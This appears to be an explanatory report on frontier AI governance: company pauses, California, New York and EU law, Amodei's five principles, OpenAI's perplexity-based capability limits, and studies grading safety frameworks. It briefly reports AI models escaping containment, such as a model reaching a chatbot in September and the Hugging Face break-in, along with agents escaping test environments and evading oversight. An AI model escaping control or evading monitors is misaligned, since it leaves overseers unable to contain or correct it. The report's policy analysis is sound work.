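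OpenAI faced the same problem in September. In an essay published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman said the pause had hurt the company's competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI decided to pause without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety requirements, according to The Indian Express's *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*.

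Amodei argues that a leading company can draw rivals towards better safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the same company also draws them towards superintelligence, for which he considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. In September he had suggested that Anthropic hold back new Opus and Mythos models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about six weeks later, although Google's new models may have met his condition by then.

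### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In his September essay, he explained why he wanted to slow down now, though the idea had made little sense to him in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from current models. He thought that if they used even another year or two to improve alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

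The United States probably could not gain that much time alone. If its companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's, slowing down by a year or two would erase their lead unless China slowed as well. Amodei proposes seeking cooperation with China while keeping the export controls that restrict its access to advanced chips.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to push ahead, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. Careful pacing might be enough if it takes a year or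 two, but if it takes ten, no American company's current lead would be long enough.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply when it matters more. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, but was speaking for himself. OpenAI's experience in September supports his argument. The company spent 11 days finding and repairing gaps in its containment after a model had done nothing worse than query a chatbot, and it might not have that long if a model were already doing serious damage.

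## Moving from company rules to shared rules and law

When OpenAI paused in September, it did not know whether its rivals had comparable safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic now want rules that bind every frontier developer. California and the European Union already have such rules, but they leave companies to write most of the details.

### Why one company's restraint may not lower the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The combined risk, meaning the chance that at least one does, is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one company stops work completely, the combined risk falls to about 3.9%. But its customers, investors and researchers may move to the other four. If this lets those companies go faster and raises each one's risk to 1.25%, the combined risk returns to about 4.9%. A rule that halved the original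 1% risk at all five companies would reduce the combined risk to about 2.5%.

Amodei makes the same argument for legislation. He writes that even if most frontier companies operate safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies can't easily solve this by agreeing to slow down, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products.

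Anthropic adds that a careful company that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but any leading company can use the argument to justify staying ahead, and it holds only if the company is more careful than those that would replace it.

Restraint can also influence rivals through hiring. Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but suspects that some candidates cite safety practices because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The method probably works best for practices that barely slow a company down, since a rival is unlikely to give up several months of progress to win over a few recruits.

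Williams and Freund argued early in 2026 that if Anthropic really believed it faced a collective problem, it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so. In June its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic had also promised to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

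### Who gains when leading companies help write the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who fears that incumbents will shut out newcomers, also distrusts the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but a fair process does not guarantee that officials will use their power well.

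The existing rules burden small companies less than this objection suggests. California's main duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Amodei's proposals also cover only companies at or near the frontier. But the burden would fall on a newcomer just as it became a serious rival. A company with $600 million a year in revenue would find licensed testing and secure computing clusters much harder to afford than Anthropic, which earned $17 billion in one quarter.

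Incumbents can also benefit by making rules too weak. If a law requires only what they already do, they can cite their compliance as evidence of safety without changing anything. The best check on a proposal is how much it would burden the company making it. Requiring a long wait before new models can help with research would burden Anthropic heavily, because it relies heavily on its own models for that work, while requiring it to publish another policy would affect it very little.

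### What the laws and the Accord require

The table covers the main instruments that apply to frontier developers' frameworks. Companies that operate across the United States also have to keep track of other state measures, such as Illinois SB 315.

| Instrument | What it asks of a company's framework | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework covering thresholds, safeguards, protection of weights, governance and internal use. Review it every year | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
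| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a similar framework | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act requires companies to test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models and report serious incidents. The code adds a written framework and a safety report on each model | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
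| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody with legal power to do so | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company must explain how it decides whether a model poses such a risk and how it responds. The law does not set the thresholds for that decision or forbid a dangerous release. It requires each company to follow its own framework, so a company with a strong framework can break the law by doing something that a weaker framework would have allowed.

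The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban, brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to their present levels.

European regulators have more power. The Commission can demand information, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter.

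At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns enough to cover a $1 million American fine in about eight minutes. An EU fine of three per cent of a year's revenue at that pace would be about $2 billion, though the EU bases its fine on the previous year's turnover, which may be lower. An American fine matters to these companies mainly because of the publicity and the evidence a court case might uncover.

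The laws also leave gaps in incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach, which hurt nobody.

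### Anthropic's voluntary policy and its legal one

In December 2025, Anthropic first published its Frontier Compliance Framework, a document for its legal duties that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework covers cyberattacks and loss of control as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic says it reflects what the company thinks best practice should be, even where this differs from the law.

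Keeping the two documents separate has a practical benefit. If Anthropic put an ambitious promise in the document it files under SB 53, missing the target could break the law, so lawyers would probably advise it to promise less. With two documents, it can experiment in one and limit the other to commitments it is confident it can meet.

The arrangement also makes the more ambitious promises easier to break. Suppose Heron's developer promises in its voluntary policy that staff won't use a new model until outsiders have tested it, but in its legal framework it says only that it considers the risks of internal use. If staff start using Heron a week before the outside tests finish, the company has broken its voluntary promise but probably not the law. If the promise had been in the legal framework, the attorney general could have sought a fine.

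Nathan Calvin, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, accused Anthropic of being the first company to create a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin complained that the compliance framework had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

SB 53 allows the weakness Calvin describes. It requires a framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight, but sets no limit on that use. A company can comply by describing how it will decide whether to use a model internally, without promising to rule out that use in any particular case.

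The law does partly cover internal use, though. Large developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and this ban could cover claims in a voluntary policy. Calvin's criticism is strongest on the decision to use a model internally, since neither duty would stop Anthropic from using a dangerous one if it reported the risk honestly.

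The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It applies mainly to models that companies put on the market. Its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) exclude a company's own models when it uses them purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only to help design its successor might be excluded, although it could be the company's most dangerous model.

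### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Amodei's November essay would close much of this gap. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Stanton summarise his five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Independent evaluators or regulators receive the sensitive details.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model. The government can block releases, internal use and further training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
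3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies observe the 60-to-90-day waiting period before a new model helps improve its successors. A qualified agency could extend it.
5. Companies cannot train or deploy models past set capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The fifth principle would legally require something close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February. This is consistent with Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. It also gives outsiders a way to test that objection, because a company worried only about competition from its rivals should welcome a strict threshold that applied to everyone.

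It matters a great deal who decides whether safety has kept up. Lifland supports the government's power to block models but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which regulators could measure more easily than they could judge a safety argument. In the simple model of research that Cotra uses, halving the computing power for experiments would slow discovery by about 29% if labour stayed the same. But AI could multiply the labour and make up the difference, so regulators would have to keep tightening the limit.

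Other critics want a ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under a ban, regulators would not have to judge each company's safety case, but they would still need a way to recognise a superintelligent model before it was finished.

#### What Chinese developers would do

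An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They learn from American companies partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to copy, so the gap might hardly change.

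ChinaTalk expects that slowing the research itself, by limiting computing power or automated research, would shrink the United States' lead, though probably not eliminate it. Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and measures against theft and distillation.

#### The prospects in Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have said AI legislation will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects President Trump's administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

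### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first limit, this would mean showing that people could still monitor the model.

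OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The software breaks a text into N tokens, which are words or parts of words, and records the probability p that the model gave to each correct token. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published several scores in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The right-hand column converts them into the geometric mean probability given to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

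| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

This measure is attractive because it remains useful when models outgrow ordinary tests. Pachocki argues that new abilities have repeatedly appeared as the score fell, though nobody knew beforehand which ones. He wants companies to agree on a limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

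#### Why the scores are hard to compare

Two companies can get different scores from models that predict equally well. Suppose one company's software divides a text into 250 tokens and another's divides it into 200. Both models give the whole text the same probability, with a total log-loss of 190. The first company reports a loss per token of 0.76 (190 ÷ 250), and the second reports 0.95 (190 ÷ 200). On OpenAI's scale, the first model looks like a mathematical breakthrough and the second looks only a little better than GPT-3.5.

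Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove that difference, but scores also depend on the choice of text, since models trained heavily on code will do better on code. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal codebase, so outsiders can't verify them, as Infocom notes. Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An independent body could test every company's models on a secret set of texts, but it would need to ensure that none of the texts had leaked into the training data.

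A common test would still miss improvements made after pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without improving its perplexity score. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they are almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as about equally capable.

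Pachocki acknowledged most of these problems, including that nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, a small improvement in the score may represent a large gain in ability. He did not propose a first limit or a date. OpenAI also did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have, so companies could endorse the idea without yet giving anything up.

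### The leaked bill and federal override of state law

Congress can stop states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject, which is called preemption. Companies often prefer one national law to 50 different ones, but a weak federal law could replace stronger state laws. In 2025, some Republicans tried to block state AI regulation without creating any federal rules to replace it. Amodei publicly opposed this, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill.

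A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz described it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, and said the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

Calvin acknowledged that the draft had some good provisions, but he objected that it would override significant parts of state law and seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous AI deployments. It would also have set what he called "an enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public call in June for the government to have the power to block models.

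In a long reply, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better and took responsibility, but rejected Calvin's wider picture of the company. He pointed out that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53 when AI regulation was politically risky, and said it had argued for a stronger version than the one that became law. Its strict biology filters frustrate legitimate scientists, and competitors use this to win customers. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China.

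This is a fair defence of Anthropic's record, and some of these choices clearly cost the company money. But the defence doesn't explain why Anthropic drafted provisions that would have made it harder for governments to stop a dangerous model. A company can accept losses for safety and still ask for a law that limits its future obligations.

Amodei was clearer in his November essay. He wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He also wrote that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. The words "in most areas" would still allow federal law to override some state laws, so the wording of the next bill Anthropic supports will show how far its position has changed.

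### What law has changed so far

The law's clearest effect is on what companies write down and report, including their compliance frameworks and the regular summaries they send California. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's voluntary risk reports contain broadly the same information that California and the EU expect. The law may have encouraged Anthropic to write these reports, but the company was already practising with its pilot report before SB 53 took effect.

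Examples of a company delaying a model because a statute required it are harder to find. The companies chose their 2026 pauses and delays themselves. This may change as European enforcement develops. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months when Amodei and Altman published their proposals.

SB 53 has already made the wording of frameworks more important, because a dispute over whether a company followed its framework can now affect its legal position as well as its reputation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for models at the High cyber level. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said those safeguards were necessary only when a model combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work independently for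 long periods, and that its framework had been ambiguous on this point.

The attorney general's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is a more serious test because it could force OpenAI to explain its decisions under oath. But the suit came four months after the attack, so even if California wins, it will affect safety mainly through what companies do before the next attack.

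## Judging whether a framework works

California's lawsuit may eventually show why OpenAI's safety framework didn't prevent the Hugging Face break-in. The framework may have lacked the right rule, staff may not have followed the rule, or the model may have escaped even though they did. People who praise or attack a framework often confuse these possibilities, and a well-written framework then gets credit for safety that nobody has measured.

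Judging whether a safety framework works takes separate evidence that the document is good, that the company follows it, and that following it lowers risk. Anyone can judge the document by reading it. Checking whether the company follows it takes records of what staff did, most of which the company holds. To show that following the framework lowers risk, someone has to estimate what would have happened without it.

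### Six questions, in order

A reviewer can learn a lot about a framework by asking six questions about one of its thresholds. The order of the questions matters, because no one can judge whether the company responded properly without being able to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

1. Is the threshold measurable? Imagine giving Heron's test results to two experts who can't confer. If they could easily disagree about whether Heron has crossed the threshold, the wording leaves the decision to the company.
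2. Does crossing it have a consequence? "Will not release" commits a company to something and "may consider" does not. The reviewer should also note which activities the rule covers, since a ban on release doesn't stop staff from using the model.
3. Who can waive it? A good framework names the person or body and lists the exceptions, including any that depend on rivals.
4. Can an outsider check compliance? A published test result or an auditor's report would help. The company's own assurance would not.
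5. What happened the last time it applied? The reviewer should compare what the company did with the version in force on that day.
6. How did the company amend it afterwards? Reading the old and new texts side by side will show weaker verbs and missing numbers.

xAI's framework shows why the history matters. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025, while the framework was still a draft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's results on cyber tests exceeded capability thresholds in that draft. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds, so someone who read only that version would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

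### Google DeepMind's framework under the six questions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, contains seven thresholds. Five are Critical Capability Levels, which mark a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and two degrees of AI research automation. The other two, called Tracked Capability Levels, are new and mark a risk of "significant" harm. One covers weapons and the other a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight.

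#### Is the threshold measurable?

Only the higher research threshold, full automation of a Google AI research team at comparable cost, comes close to being measurable. Google could check it against a real team's output and budget.

The lower research threshold requires AI progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The low end of METR's estimate for Anthropic is progress 1.5 times as fast as before, and two experts could reasonably disagree about whether that would be substantial. Google gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example in its February 2025 version, but Stelling and colleagues found that it removed the example in version 3.0.

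Google's weapons thresholds compare a model's help with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release can't shift the baseline. But the company doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, makes the same complaint and finds it unclear which tests would show that a model had crossed the oversight threshold.

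#### Does crossing it have a consequence?

Google commits to withholding a model that passes a threshold from public release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk. At a Critical level, that body must also have a safety case. For the research and oversight thresholds, the same rule covers "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research. For the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds, it covers only external use, because Google thinks background checks and access limits already deal with misuse by staff.

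Google promises a full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but sets no such deadline for internal deployment. So staff could use a model for months before anyone had fully tested whether it needed the internal safeguards.

Google's security rules are looser still. It recommends a security level for each Critical threshold, but it can decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It recommends very strong protection at the higher research threshold, but says the whole industry must adopt it.

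#### Who can waive it?

Google's framework refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it, and its section on governance is three sentences long. The February 2025 version named three internal councils. The Future of Life Institute also found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of Google's executives. This is the weakest part of the framework, because a reviewer can't assess the independence of an unnamed body.

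#### Can an outsider check compliance?

An outsider could check very little using Google's framework alone. Google says it "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities when a model past a Critical threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It will review its compliance at least once a year, but doesn't promise to publish the result. It may consult outside experts, but doesn't say when or what they would see. Regulators in Europe and California can learn more through their reporting rules.

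#### What happened the last time it applied?

The framework doesn't require Google to publish an account of each occasion, so a reviewer has to piece the history together from model cards, which can be late, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's was. For each of the Gemini 4 models released in autumn 2026, the reviewer would want to know whether it set off an early warning, what Google changed in response, and whether the release date moved. Until Google answers those questions, it deserves neither credit nor blame on this point.

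#### How did Google amend it?

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced as "our most comprehensive approach yet", covered more risks than the previous version, but Stelling and colleagues found that it was also looser. It no longer said that safety cases "will be updated", only that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also allowed Google to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond that from competitors' models.

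Version 3.1 tightened the framework in several ways. The Tracked levels start the process earlier, and the recommended security for the three misuse thresholds now covers insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google lists these changes at the end of the document but doesn't explain them, and its entry for version 3.0 gives only a date. The GovAI reviewer calls version 3.1 a meaningful improvement, which seems right. But even if Google followed it faithfully, an outsider would struggle to confirm that.

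### Grading the documents

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) set out criteria for grading frameworks when only four companies had published one. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI later graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion, then combined the scores into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They gave firm promises higher scores than discretionary ones.

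The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what their peers already promise. On governance alone, that company would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

On other subjects, there is little to copy. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

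Some of the highest scores went to companies rarely discussed in debates about frontier safety. Amazon scored 74% for protecting its models because it named specific encryption standards, while xAI scored zero on the same criterion. But a company may find it easier to promise a lot when its models are unlikely to require it to act on those promises soon.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. For its summer 2026 index, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. Only four indicators concern safety frameworks, while others cover watermarking, privacy, military use and whistleblowing. Each expert decides how to weigh the evidence and gives each company a letter grade in each domain. The institute averages these grades and does not reveal the individual ones.

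### Checking what companies did

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of company conduct. It used 30 yes-or-no indicators to score 16 companies on eight commitments made to the White House from July 2023. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

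The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest with four. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 363 of 480. They blamed many disagreements on vague promises, such as one to "empower" trust and safety teams. Some high scores also mean little. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no images or audio passed automatically. Among the eight companies that did, it was 84%.

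The study also can't show that the promises caused the behaviour. OpenAI would probably have tested its models for dangerous abilities even if it had made no promises at the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making each promise, companies report what they did to fulfil it and whether they changed anything because of it.

The easiest Seoul commitment to check is the promise to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies, including ten of the original sixteen signatories, and named six signatories without a framework: Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, and two that joined later, 01.AI and MiniMax. IBM and Samsung, which also signed in May 2024, appear in neither group. The most important Seoul promise, to stop if a risk can't be kept below the threshold, is much harder to check because outsiders rarely know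 when a company has reached that point.

A company can publish a framework and not follow it. For example, xAI published Grok 4's model card late even though, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it had committed to sharing test results. Nolan (2025) reported a week after the launch that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but had given no details. That autumn, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported another breach soon after the company had published its final policy.

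### Why the same company gets different scores

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | 80% | 83% | 77% | 67% | Did not sign |
| Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Frameworks domain (Future of Life Institute) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

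Google's score is about four times lower in the second row than in the first because the two studies applied different standards. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for any adequate public evidence that a company had kept a fairly modest promise. Stelling and colleagues compared each company's framework document with practices that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing companies within a study, but not across studies.

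The choice of weights can change even the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute puts Meta well behind. In the four parts of the SaferAI grading, Meta scored 23, 27, 20 and 15%, and Google DeepMind scored 22, 21, 27 and 12%. Without governance, the last part, both would average 23.3%. If risk treatment, the third part, counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%, so a reader who cares most about safeguards could reasonably reverse the published order.

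Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. It would have kept its C+ if one expert had graded it a full letter higher in two domains, which would have raised its score by about 0.05, assuming all seven experts graded every domain and the domains counted equally. The institute had also added two indicators since the previous edition, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean the company got worse.

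Grades also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause. On 30 December, xAI issued a framework that it says complies with California's law (xAI, 2025). A later version took effect on 30 June, 27 days after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence (xAI, 2026).

### Objections to the scores

A company can fairly object that graders reward good paperwork. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a company that does more than it publishes. They gave all twelve companies zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed, separately from its framework, that it could not veto METR's findings, but a grader who reads only frameworks would miss that promise.

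Companies can also reasonably cite the need for secrecy, especially about security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that companies had mostly promised the White House that they would take certain steps, not that they would publish proof. But for each of the three points on weight security, at least one company disclosed enough to earn it, so some disclosure is clearly possible.

Companies may also disagree with what a grader counts as good. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, four of the nine companies, didn't. Another is support for an October 2025 statement against racing to build superintelligence, so a company could manage its models well and still lose credit for rejecting that position.

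The sharpest disagreement is over promises to pause. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening theirs, and the institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. Anthropic has defended its change at length, but graders can answer that their job is to record what a company promises, and that Anthropic now promises less.

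SaferAI has interests of its own. It helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which then came third in SaferAI's ratings. Its staff also helped design the risk management method its criteria come from. SaferAI discloses its work for G42 and publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its rank. They can't check the Future of Life Institute's grades in the same way because those are confidential.

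### Whether following a framework lowers risk

Nobody has shown directly that following a framework makes a catastrophe less likely. When Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could become much safer by copying one another, they only assume that better documents are associated with lower risk.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that frameworks work. Suppose twelve companies have each spent two years under a framework, for a total of 24 company-years. If each company had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of a clean record would be 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. At 5% a year, it would still be about 29%. A clean record is therefore quite likely even if the risk is far too high, and companies without frameworks have the same record.

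Smaller failures are easier to study because there are more of them. A company could give skilled attackers the same model with and without the safeguards its framework requires, then compare how long a successful jailbreak takes. If the typical time rose from two hours to 40, the safeguards would clearly be slowing attackers down. The company could also compare how often agents escape their test environments per thousand runs before and after a new monitoring rule. Anthropic's search for jailbreaks and OpenAI's escape exercise in September produced some evidence of this kind, though neither company compared the result with what would have happened without its framework.

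A company may have good commercial reasons to add a safeguard even without a safety framework, so the framework should get credit only for what it changes. For example, it might lead the company to add a filter three months earlier or stop a release that executives would otherwise have approved. To find such cases, an embedded evaluator would need to see the company's plans from before a model reached the framework's threshold, as well as the decision that followed.
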